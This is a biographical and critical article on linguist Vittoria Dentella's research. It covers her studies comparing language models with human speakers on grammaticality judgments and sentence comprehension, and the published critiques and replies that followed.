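# Vittoria Dentella and her tests of language models against human speakers

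## From Tarragona to Pavia: her career and the question she works on

Vittoria Dentella is a linguist at the University of Pavia, in Italy, who compares how people and language models handle language. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text; those behind products such as ChatGPT can also answer questions and write essays. Dentella and her co-authors gave models and human volunteers the same short tasks, such as deciding whether an English sentence is correct. They counted the right answers and checked whether the answers changed when they repeated a question. They concluded that the models did not have a human-like command of language, but other researchers who re-ran some of the tests disagreed. Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024 and newer ones have since overtaken them, so her scores describe only the models she tested, as they were at the time.

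### Education, posts and collaborators

Her earliest traceable work is about language loss after brain damage. The University of Padua's repository holds a thesis under her name, *Linguistic gender in transcortical aphasia*, dated 14 October 2020. People with transcortical aphasia have trouble speaking or understanding but can still repeat what they hear. Linguistic gender is the sorting of nouns into classes, such as masculine and feminine in Italian. The author is very probably the same Dentella, since the name matches and she later worked on a related subject. In January 2023 she was first author of a talk on agrammatism, the loss of grammatical words and endings, at a neuropsychology workshop in Bressanone.

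Dentella did her doctorate at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona under Evelina Leivada, a linguist who had arrived there in 2020. According to Leivada's *curriculum vitae* (2025), the university and the European Commission gave her a grant to hire a doctoral student for 2021 to 2024, and she hired Dentella. Isabel Oltra-Massuet co-advised the dissertation, *Large Language Models: Language abilities and limitations*. Leivada left for the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in January 2023, halfway through. Dentella stayed, and her papers of December 2023 and January 2024 still list Tarragona's Department of English and German Studies as her address.

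By June 2025 she had moved to Pavia. That month's version of *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), a study of whether larger models do better, gives her affiliation as Pavia's Department of Brain and Behavioral Sciences. Vernon Press's contents list for a 2026 book with a chapter by her also lists her at Pavia, and there is no sign of a later move. Her job title there and the date of her doctoral defence do not seem to be public, and it is unclear from the public record which degree the Padua thesis was for.

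Nearly all her papers have several authors, and the same few names recur. Leivada is a research professor of ICREA, a Catalan institution that funds senior researchers. She works mainly on language variation and bilingual development, according to ICREA's biography *Leivada, Evelina*. Fritz Günther is a psychologist at the Humboldt University of Berlin. Elliot Murphy works in the neurosurgery department of UTHealth Houston. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, is a prominent critic of the AI industry. In an article for her university's science magazine, Leivada (2025) cites his book *Taming Silicon Valley* for the view that AI systems are indifferent to whether their words are true.

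Some of these people had taken a position before Dentella's first results on language models came out. Murphy and Leivada published *A model for learning strings is not a model of language learning* in 2022, and in 2023 they and Marcus reported that the image generator DALL·E 2 failed to capture common syntactic processes. These earlier views help explain why the researchers read a model's failure as evidence about the nature of the system, where a more sympathetic reader might blame the test. They don't discredit the data from the 2023 grammaticality study, which the researchers posted for anyone to re-analyse.

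### The study of bilingual advantages and disadvantages

Dentella's first papers from Tarragona were about people who speak two languages. The most substantial is Dentella, Masullo and Leivada (2024), *Bilingual disadvantages are systematically compensated by bilingual advantages across tasks and populations*. Camilla Masullo was a doctoral student whom Leivada had hired through the same scheme.

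The paper addresses a long-running dispute in psychology about the effects of bilingualism. Some experimenters find that bilinguals do better than monolinguals at tasks that require them to ignore a distraction or resolve a conflict. Others find that bilinguals do worse at naming things or listing the members of a category, and still others find no difference. Most researchers report a gain or a loss in isolation. Dentella and her co-authors asked how often both occur in the same kinds of people.

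In March 2021 they searched five databases for articles containing "bilingual" and "disadvantage". They started from disadvantages because earlier work had suggested that such findings are harder to publish. The search returned 150 articles, and the 39 studies that met their criteria covered 60 experiments and 7,830 participants. About 30% of the studies reported an advantage, either alone or alongside a disadvantage, and about 30% reported no effect. The other 16 studies, about 40%, reported only a disadvantage. For each of those 16, they then looked for research on the most similar group they could find, matching age, languages and type of bilingualism. In every case, other researchers had reported an advantage.

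They also compared hypotheses using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The factor was about 45 for the hypothesis that studies tend to find some effect of bilingualism, good or bad, which is strong support. It was 0.69 for the hypothesis that one type of effect is more common than the other, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive. When they gave larger studies more weight, this second factor fell to 0.22, meaning that the data were about four and a half times more probable if gains and losses were equally common.

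Searching for the word "disadvantage" could have biased the sample, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 105 studies from two earlier meta-analyses that had used other search terms. The results were close to the original ones, at 1.22 without weighting and 0.26 with it.

Their explanation is that the mind has limited resources, so an improvement in one function must come with a loss in another. Leivada had already reported such a trade-off. She and two colleagues tested people on grammatical illusions, which are sentences that seem grammatical but are not, and found that bilinguals were better at catching the flaw but slower to answer. Other researchers in the sample found that bilinguals could list more words beginning with a given letter but fewer words from a given category.

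The tally is consistent with this idea but does not establish it. The authors write that two opposite effects make a trade-off only if they share an origin, and most of the studies they counted do not test for one. The counts mix different people doing different tasks, so they cannot show that a person's gain in one task compensates for the same person's loss in another. The matching exercise is also weaker than its perfect score suggests, because the authors searched a very large literature for an advantage and, as they admit, some of the matches were loose.

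A team led by Minna Lehtonen analysed 152 studies and found no reliable benefit for cognitive control in adults, along with a small disadvantage in verbal fluency. Dentella and colleagues count that disadvantage as indirect evidence of a benefit somewhere else. If every disadvantage is treated as a sign of a hidden advantage, it is hard to say what result would count against the trade-off.

### Judging sentences

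Dentella later tested machines with grammaticality judgments, a method closely related to the test with grammatical illusions. In a grammaticality judgment, a researcher shows someone a sentence and asks whether it follows the rules of the language. An adult speaker of English accepts "I ate an apple" and rejects "I eated an apple". The rejections matter more to linguists because a recording of someone's speech shows what that person can say, but not what they would reject.

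*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reviews research indicating that such judgments are fairly robust. Linguists can collect them even from speakers of dying varieties who have had little schooling, provided they ask people to go by how they use the language and ignore what a teacher would call correct.

Acceptability, by contrast, is how natural a sentence seems to a speaker. Speakers can reject sentences that follow the rules of grammar and accept ones that don't. "The patient the nurse the clinic hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical, but most readers will stumble over it and many will call it wrong. "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it means. Speakers may also accept or reject a form because of the kind of person it makes them sound like.

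Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics, drew a related distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion, perhaps while tired, distracted or short of memory. Someone who knows that "eated" is wrong may still press the wrong key on the hundredth sentence of an experiment. Linguists therefore ask many people, or ask the same person several times, and look for a pattern in the answers rather than concluding from one slip that the person lacks the rule.

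Dentella and colleagues predicted from this that if a model has learned a rule, its answers should be at least as consistent as a person's, because it does not get tired and has no social identity to protect. The prediction is reasonable, but it leaves out a source of inconsistency that people do not have, which comes from the way models produce text.

### How a model answers a question

A language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that it could add next to a text. After "I ate an", "apple" gets a high probability and "the" a very low one. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

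Prompting means testing a model by asking it a question in words and scoring the reply. When a researcher asks whether a sentence is grammatically correct, the model gives "yes" and "no" each some probability and chooses between them at random, as it does when generating any other text. If the two probabilities are close, the same question can produce different answers. Dentella and her co-authors knew this, but they hold that randomness may vary the wording of an answer and should not turn a yes into a no, at least in a system that people are supposed to rely on. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but it is a less clear measure of what the model has learned, since a model that gives the right answer a 70% probability has learned something. Another method compares the probabilities that the model gives to a correct sentence and a faulty one, without asking it a question. Much of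 the later argument over Dentella's results is about which method to trust.

Companies train text-predicting models further to make them helpful assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Two of the three OpenAI models in the 2023 study, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, had gone through RLHF. The older text-davinci-002 was trained on examples that people had written or rated highly.

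Dentella and her co-authors think this extra training makes the models' mistakes more telling. Children rarely hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, and parents correct wrong words or sounds more often than grammar. The researchers argue that models receive rich information about bad sentences and still fail to reject them, while people learn to do so with almost none. This probably overstates the contrast, because raters score whole answers, largely for usefulness, and a fluent model seldom produces an ungrammatical sentence for them to mark down. The models did, however, have a large advantage over any child in the amount of text they had learned from.

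### The claim that models are theories of language

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, provoked linguists in 2023 when he circulated *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Chomsky and his followers had long held that children could not work out grammar from what they hear unless they were born with a good deal of it. Piantadosi replied that language models learn to write grammatical English from text alone, with no grammar built in. He also argued that the models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than generative linguistics had produced.

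Chomsky argued in the 1950s that whether a sentence is grammatical cannot depend on whether anyone has said it, whether it makes sense or how probable it is. His famous example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was nonsense and very improbable, yet any English speaker could recognise it as well formed. Dentella and colleagues attribute the failures they found to language models' reliance on probability. The inference is not conclusive, because a model that has learned which kinds of word follow which could still rate Chomsky's sentence as much more probable than the same words in a scrambled order.

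Piantadosi's manuscript cannot have prompted Dentella's first experiment, because she and her co-authors questioned the three models between November 2022 and February 2023, and he released it in March. By the time they published, in December, the idea that models could serve as theories of language was circulating widely, and they presented their results as a test of it.

They reasoned that a person who has learned a rule applies it wherever it holds and notices when someone breaks it. A model that has learned the same rule should judge sentences correctly and give the same answer each time. A model that fails either test may still be a useful tool, but it is doubtful as a theory of what speakers know.

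A defender of the models can answer that using a rule and reporting on it are separate skills. A three-year-old speaks in sentences but would struggle to understand a question about grammatical correctness. Dentella and her co-authors anticipated a similar argument. They pointed out that the models did not decline the question or return an error. They also objected that nobody can test the claim that models have human-like language if its supporters may dismiss any test that works for humans as unsuitable for machines. This objection is strong against someone who rejects every test, but less so against a critic who proposes a different one and runs it on the same sentences.

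## Asking models whether a sentence is grammatical

### The 2023 experiment

For their grammaticality study, published in *PNAS* in December 2023, Dentella and colleagues chose eight features of English grammar, including centre embedding, plural agreement and the order of adverbs. They used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each feature, 80 in all. One feature was the use of words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* reprints some of the sentences. "No customers that the salesmen assisted have expressed any optimism for a full refund" is grammatical, because "no" applies to the whole sentence. "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism for a bad trial" is ungrammatical, because although "no" comes before "ever", it sits inside the clause about the businessmen and has no effect on "ever".

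The researchers asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, in random order. They tested text-davinci-002 (davinci2) in November 2022, text-davinci-003 (davinci3) in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023, collecting 2,400 answers in total. They also recruited 80 native speakers online. Each person judged the ten sentences for one feature, ten times each, by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. The researchers excluded 14 other people who had misjudged easy check sentences such as "Red is new door the".

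| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | Correct on grammatical sentences (calculated) | Correct on ungrammatical sentences (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so all three models did only a little better than chance. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's overall figures, which is possible because exactly half the sentences were grammatical. For davinci3, let *g* be the share of grammatical sentences it accepted and *u* the share of ungrammatical ones. Its yes rate is the average of *g* and *u*, so *g* + *u* = 1.782. Its accuracy is the average of *g* and 1 − *u*, so *g* − *u* = 0.112. That makes *g* about 95% and *u* about 83%, which means davinci3 rejected only about 17% of the ungrammatical sentences.

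Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models were not sensitive to the errors. This is a little too strong, since davinci3 accepted grammatical sentences 11 percentage points more often than ungrammatical ones, and davinci2 did so 18 points more often. The models distinguished the two weakly, and a strong bias toward answering yes obscured most of the difference. On plural agreement, they even caught errors more often than chance. On centre embedding, however, they were at chance on the grammatical sentences despite the bias. Dentella and colleagues suspect that the models can judge grammaticality when word order reveals it but fail when it depends on structure.

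People and models did not differ significantly on the grammatical sentences. People were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones, and their accuracy improved as the sentences were repeated.

The researchers measured the stability of the models' answers by counting oscillations and deviations. An oscillation is a change of answer from one presentation of a sentence to the next, and the number of deviations is the number of times the less frequent answer came up. The sequences YYYYYNNNNN and YNYNYNYNYN both have five deviations, but the first has one oscillation and the second has nine, the most possible in ten answers. The models averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence, and the estimated chance of an oscillation was between 18% and 26%.

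Dentella and colleagues read this wavering as a sign that the models had no strategy. But a program that answered at random, with an 87% chance of a yes each time, would waver about as often while still having a steady preference for yes. The researchers checked whether the wavering explained the low accuracy by keeping only the more frequent answer to each sentence. The share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell. Randomness therefore didn't cause the errors, and if anything it had slightly reduced the bias toward yes.

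### The critique: comparing probabilities

A group led by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy thought the question itself was the problem, because answering it requires understanding the term "grammatically correct". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) therefore measured davinci2 and davinci3 without asking them anything. For each of the sentences, they wrote a second that differed only in the feature under test, forming a minimal pair. They then computed the surprisal of both sentences, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole string of words. A model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal.

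By this measure the two models scored at or near 100% on every feature except centre embedding, where people were also below chance, at 47.1%. The less surprising a sentence was to a model compared with its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. The difference in surprise therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in how often people accepted each sentence, which is a close match given how badly the models had done when asked.

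Hu and colleagues also disputed the answer key. Every anaphora sentence marked ungrammatical in the 2023 study used "themselves" for one person, such as a foreman who "saved themselves" after a cave-in. Many English speakers accept this, and the participants split into a group that rejected such sentences and a group that accepted them all. The key also counted adverb orders like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, but participants accepted them in 43% of judgments. Dentella and her co-authors had attributed people's mistakes mainly to tiredness and distraction, though they allowed for some variation between speakers. Variation seems a much better explanation for these sentences.

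Finally, the people had pressed one of two keys, while the models could give any reply. When the critics gave models the same instruction to answer C or N, the yes-response bias disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not included, scored higher than the human participants, even on the disputed answer key. But davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance despite the new instruction. The original finding that these two models could not answer the question correctly therefore still held, and the dispute is over what it means.

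### The reply and its three caveats

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from their study. This objection is weak, because anyone who builds pairs from single sentences has to write the other half of each pair. Their objection to the scoring was stronger. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the critics had counted the final letter as a correct answer. A person would almost certainly get no credit for that reply. But when Leivada's team marked all such replies as wrong, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did well.

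Their main argument was about the pairs: a person can say that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version beside it. They reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammar, sentences above some cut-off should be ungrammatical and those below it grammatical. The best possible cut-off in the critics' data sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the models' scores when asked whether sentences were grammatical. In a longer response, they repeated the test on 13 open models and two sets of sentences and got between 55% and 61%.

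In the longer response, Dentella and her co-authors also set out three caveats about this kind of research. They called the first the problem of unlicensed generalizations, meaning that success on one task does not establish a general ability, just as a stopped clock can show the right time without working. They added that failure on one task does not establish a general inability either, and said they had never claimed otherwise. Yet the 2023 paper went well beyond one task when it offered, as the simplest explanation of its results, that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of words.

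They call the problem they had raised in 2023 the "human-like paradox", meaning that supporters call models human-like but rule out the tests that work for humans. Nobody can measure the probability that a person's brain assigns to a sentence, so the critics had compared models' probabilities with people's judgments. The paradox is a partly justified objection to the critics' free use of the word "human-like". It is a weaker objection to their comparison, because two different measurements can still agree, and these did.

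Researchers apply a double standard when they give humans and models different tasks, or score the same task differently for each. The complaints about pairs and about "Karen C" both concern double standards.

### What a probability can show

The cut-off argument sounds reasonable, but it depends on the idea that grammar is the main influence on a sentence's probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out why it is not. They treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two things, how likely anyone is to want to express that message and how likely they are to express it with or without an error. If *m* is the message and ε is the small chance of an error, then approximately:

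log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical partner) = log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

The two sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so comparing their probabilities cancels the effect of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. In a mixed set of sentences the messages differ, and they can easily affect the probabilities more than the grammar does. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

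Sentence length also prevents any probability cut-off from perfectly separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be of any length, and their probability tends towards zero as they get longer. A language model gives every string a probability above zero, so for any ungrammatical string there are infinitely many grammatical ones that are less probable.

The researchers tested their theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences, no scoring method they tried had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one. Within pairs, the models ranked the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly would also fail the pooled test, which answers the cut-off argument. But the models still got about one pair in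 five wrong, so the near-perfect scores on Dentella's sentences may not hold for English grammar in general.

*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* points out that the researcher, not the model, interprets a low probability as ungrammaticality. The probability may reflect only that a sentence is unlikely, and nothing inside the model may correspond to an error.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a representation of grammaticality inside 25 open models. A model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged these lists over a set of grammatical sentences and over a set of ungrammatical ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space, and they classified new sentences by their position along it. They took the example sentences from linguistics papers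 and a syntax textbook, then tested the classifier on 67 other datasets, each covering a different contrast in English grammar. They counted a dataset as a success if the classifier beat one built from shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

Li and Kim tested whether their classifier was only tracking probability by rebuilding it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it was, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. A classifier built on one kind of error usually worked on others. One built on English also worked on Russian, Chinese and other languages with little loss in the Llama models, though much less well in some other models.

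This is the best evidence so far that some models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by more than their likelihood. It also works on single sentences, which Leivada and her co-authors had asked for. But in the five models with the strongest signal, the successful English classifiers were right only about two-thirds of the time, although a more elaborate method might do better. Li and Kim also have not shown how a model makes this distinction, or that it uses it when someone asks whether a sentence is correct.

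### What a question can show

Hu and Levy had already argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that asking a model about grammar is different from measuring what it has learned. Hu's later work illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a company removes the word "grammatical" from a model's training text. The model would learn as much about English sentences as it would have otherwise, but it would fail Dentella's test completely.

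The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. They warn that a demand trivial for people may not be trivial for a model. In one case they discuss, researchers had found that people handled clauses nested inside each other better than models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples to make the comparison fairer, they did as well as the people or better.

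Anyone could use this argument to excuse any failure, so it needs evidence in each case. That evidence exists for davinci2 and davinci3, which misjudged the sentences but assigned sensible probabilities to them. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) suggests one way the ability gets lost. In its tests, various models choosing the better of two sentences tended to begin by paraphrasing or translating them, and often smoothed over the feature that was wrong.

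Asking a model questions does not always underrate it. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 open models on sentences that differ only in stress. If Mary gave a single book to her teacher and another to her friend, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Every model beat chance when he compared probabilities. Small models did badly when he asked them, but the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family did much better when he asked them to choose between the two sentences than when he compared their probabilities. He suggests that this is because models rarely write words in capitals unprompted, which makes both versions improbable and the comparison less clear. When he marked the stress with random symbols instead, accuracy fell more for probability comparisons than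 for direct choices.

Pasternak also found that larger models generally did better at choosing between two sentences than at answering yes or no about one, which was the format the 2023 study used. He compares a model's probabilities to language production and its answers to language comprehension, and suggests that neither is the only correct measure.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, give another reason to distinguish between asking a model about a sentence and measuring the probability it assigns to that sentence. Both methods gave accurate results in 21 open models, but a model's answers did not predict its own probabilities any better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. People are thought to consult their own grammar when they judge a sentence, and there is no sign that these models do anything similar.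 So even a perfect score on Dentella's test would not show that a model judges sentences the way people do. Dentella and her colleagues later avoided part of the problem by asking models what simple sentences meant.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4 had done well in the critics' tests. Dentella, Günther and Leivada had tested it under the original procedure in September 2023, and published the results as *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* in *PLOS ONE* in July 2025. They kept the four features that had given the earlier models the most trouble: anaphora, centre embedding, comparatives and words like "any". They gave each of the 40 sentences ten times to ChatGPT-4 and ten times to Google's Bard, and reused the earlier answers from ChatGPT (here called ChatGPT-3.5) and from the human participants.

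ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. Its lead came from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. Since half the sentences were grammatical, its score on the ungrammatical ones must have been about 67%, well above chance but below people's. By the same arithmetic, it answered yes about 63% of the time, so it still had some yes-response bias, although the researchers say it no longer did. It was also more likely than people to change its answer to a sentence (12.5% against 9.6%). When the researchers counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people.

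They conclude that size matters but is unlikely to close the gap alone, and they attribute the rest of the gap to three differences between human and machine learning. But three models from two companies are too few to support much of a forecast, especially since the models also differed in training. ChatGPT-3.5 had more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than Bard and did no better. The disputed "themselves" sentences also make up a quarter of the ungrammatical items, though the people were scored with the same answer key.

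The authors warn that the test sentences had been online since the first study, so they may have been in the training data for ChatGPT-4 and Bard. That would make ChatGPT-4's improvement less impressive and its remaining errors more striking. The risk is greater for anyone who repeats the test now.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 80 sentences on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest results for recent models are Pasternak's on Gemma 4, which concern a different part of grammar. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports how the older GPT-4 rated new sentences in English and Norwegian. GPT-4 was 100% accurate on two difficult English constructions, including the parasitic gap, where one question word serves two verbs, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" On questions where the question word applies to both halves of a joined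 clause, such as "What did Mary buy and John sell?", it scored 83% in English and 29% in Norwegian.

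## Asking models what a simple sentence says

Dentella and her co-authors designed their next experiment to avoid Hu and Levy's objection that judging grammar is a separate skill from knowing it. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), they gave models short texts and asked what had happened in them, which is also much closer to how people ordinarily use models than asking for grammar judgments is. They posted a first version in February 2023, questioned the models between December 2023 and February 2024, and published the study in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024.

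### Forty questions about who did what

One of the texts is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary," followed by the question "In this context, did Mary deceive Lucy?" The answer is yes. The second half of the sentence is passive, so Lucy comes first although she is the victim, and "by" marks Mary as the deceiver. A reader who took the first name in each half to be the deceiver would wrongly answer no.

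The other 39 questions are similar. Half of the texts mention three people and half mention five. The authors avoided negation and pronouns and chose common verbs such as "cook", "hug" and "kiss". The right answer was yes for 20 questions and no for the other 20, so chance accuracy was again 50%.

They tested seven models: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard and Gemini, Meta's Llama 2, and two other open models, Falcon and Mixtral. Each model got every question three times with no limit on the length of its reply, and three more times with the instruction "Answer using just one word". That made 240 replies per model and 1,680 across all seven. They also recruited 400 native speakers of English, 200 for each of the two conditions. Each person answered 20 of the questions three times, which gave another 24,000 replies. The abstract of the July 2024 preprint gives the total as 26,680, but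 1,680 and 24,000 add up to 25,680.

The scoring rules seemed generous. Most models ignored the instruction to answer in one word, and when they did, Dentella and her co-authors scored only the first relevant part of the reply. In the open setting, they accepted any reply without a clear error, even if it never answered directly.

ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time across the two settings. Falcon and Llama 2 both scored 66%, Mixtral was at chance, and Bard was significantly below it. As a group, the seven models did not do significantly better than chance, and the authors put this result in their abstract. It is not very informative, because it averages models as different as ChatGPT-4 and Bard, which was wrong more often than right.

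People were more accurate than the models and changed their answers less. Falcon, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all three times to 83% of the questions. Gemini did so for 80%, but the answer it repeated was often wrong. Most models did better when told to answer in one word, while people did equally well with or without that instruction. Every person gave one-word answers even when free to write more.

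Of the 400 people, 51 made no mistakes. Dentella and her co-authors compared ChatGPT-4 with these 51 and concluded that even the best model was worse than the best people. The comparison is biased towards the people because it uses only the top eighth of a large group, and because a person needed 60 correct replies for a perfect score while the model needed 240.

Gemini's reply to one question is better evidence of a failure to understand. The text was "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", and the question was whether anyone had read to Franck. According to the text, John had, so the answer is yes. Gemini replied at length that it was impossible to say. It suggested that Franck might only have been in the room, and said it would need to know what John was reading and how the men were related.

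Dentella and her co-authors concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. They suggested that this was because the models have no built-in operation for combining the meanings of words, and they warned against trusting fluent answers in fields such as medicine. The case for any conclusion about language models in general depends on the scores, because a strange reply from Gemini in February 2024 cannot support one.

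### The critique: people who could not look back

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, circulated in May 2025) argued that the study had overestimated the people and underestimated the models. Adele Goldberg is a linguist at Princeton, and two of her co-authors, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, had also worked on the critique of the grammaticality study. An expanded version by Rakshit, Hu and colleagues appeared in the journal *Open Mind* in March 2026 as *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*.

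Dentella and her co-authors had described their texts as minimally complex, but the critics found them hard to follow, with too many names, too little punctuation and much irrelevant information. They suspected that the original participants had averaged 90% only because the text stayed on the screen with the question. So they gave the same questions to 120 new people. Half saw the text and question together, as in the original study, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

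| Who answered (one-word answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, text and question together | 85.2% |
| People, question after the text | 73.0% |
| Falcon, December 2023 | 76% |
| GPT-4, December 2023 | 81% |
| o1-mini, 2025 | 100% |
| GPT-5, December 2025 | 100% |

The scores for Falcon and GPT-4 come from the original replies. They differ from the averages of 66% and 83% because they cover only the one-word setting. The preprint calls OpenAI's newer model both o1 and o1-mini, while the published version uses o1-mini. Like GPT-5, o1-mini is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering.

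Even with the text in view, the new participants did worse than the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to the original team counting two very easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red, in its accuracy figures. Dentella and colleagues state that they left these questions out. Even counting them would not explain the gap, because they made up only about 5% of the trials. Adding them to the new data, with every answer correct, would raise accuracy from 85.2% to about 86%. Repetition may be a better explanation, since the original participants saw each question three times and the new ones saw it once. In the grammaticality study, people had improved as the sentences were repeated.

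### Which people to compare with a model

Whether GPT-4 and Falcon did better or worse than people depends on which figure is used for comparison, 73% or 85%. The critics prefer 73%, arguing that people normally take in language once, in order, and that readers look back mainly when they have failed to understand. They consider searching a text for an answer closer to solving a puzzle. They grant that a model can use every word of the text while it answers, but note that some models' predictions match the time people spend on each word when they read without looking back.

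This last argument is weak for the models in question. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that the match has been getting worse since about 2022 as models have become better at predicting text. One reason they give is that models, unlike people, have a near-perfect short-term memory for earlier words. The study that the critics cite for the match, which Oh co-wrote, found it closest in models trained on about two billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on as many as 15 trillion words.

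A person who can see the text is in much the same position as a model, so 85.2% is the fairer figure for comparing how well each works out what a text means. By that standard, people did better than all seven of the original models, as Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge, though they beat GPT-4 by only about four percentage points. The 73% figure partly measures memory, because someone who has just read five names does not know which one the question will be about. But that figure does undermine the original authors' claim to have set "an extremely low bar", because the task is not effortless for people if they need to look back at the text to do well.

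### Kisses, and what "no" means

Forty percent of the questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. One text reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The correct answer is listed as "no", but a reader might assume that Donna kissed her back. Dentella and her co-authors discuss this example and accept that some people will answer "yes".

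The critics found that people in both of their groups made more mistakes on these questions, as did the original participants and the two weakest models, Google's Bard and Gemini. They estimate that a verb of this kind made the odds of a correct answer more than five times lower for the original participants and seven to nine times lower for the two models. They take this as a sign that people and models respond to the same implications. That is plausible, but their analysis does not separate the effect of the verbs from that of other differences between the questions, such as the number of names.

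Their further complaint, that the answer key forces people to ignore anything a text merely implies, is not quite right, because many of the "no" answers depend on an implication. The text about Molly does not rule out a kiss from someone it does not mention, so "no" is correct only if the reader assumes that the text is complete. Most people make that assumption without noticing. A model could therefore lose a point for inferring too much, by assuming a returned kiss, or for inferring too little. Mixtral inferred too little when it replied that a text did not give enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John. That answer is much more defensible than Gemini's about Franck.

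### Scoring the long answers

The critics also checked how the original team had scored the open replies and found that some scores were plainly wrong. For example, the team had marked Falcon wrong for answering that Molly laughed at Andrew, which was what the text stated. In the preprint, two of the critics rescored the replies and disagreed with 25% of the original scores. For the published version, the critics had 350 people judge all 840 open replies, with at least five judges for each question, and overturned a score only when at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it.

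By this test, 191 replies (22.7%) that the team had marked wrong were right, and 54 (6.4%) that it had marked right were wrong. Correcting these scores would raise the models' accuracy in the open setting by about 16 percentage points, which is a large change, but would not affect the one-word results. The judges clearly supported the original score for only 32.7% of the replies, and for about 38% they did not reach 80% agreement either way. Many of the replies were too muddled for any scoring to be very reliable.

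The critics were sometimes too generous themselves. In one text Mary kisses Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. Mixtral answered yes, partly because Mary had "engaged in kissing activity". Goldberg and colleagues count this as a sound justification, but it seems to confuse kissing with being kissed. They also object to the low mark for a reply in which Llama 2 gave the expected answer, "No", but explained that Mary had received the kisses and that therefore nobody had kissed her. This explanation contradicts itself, and it is the kind of error that had worried Dentella's team.

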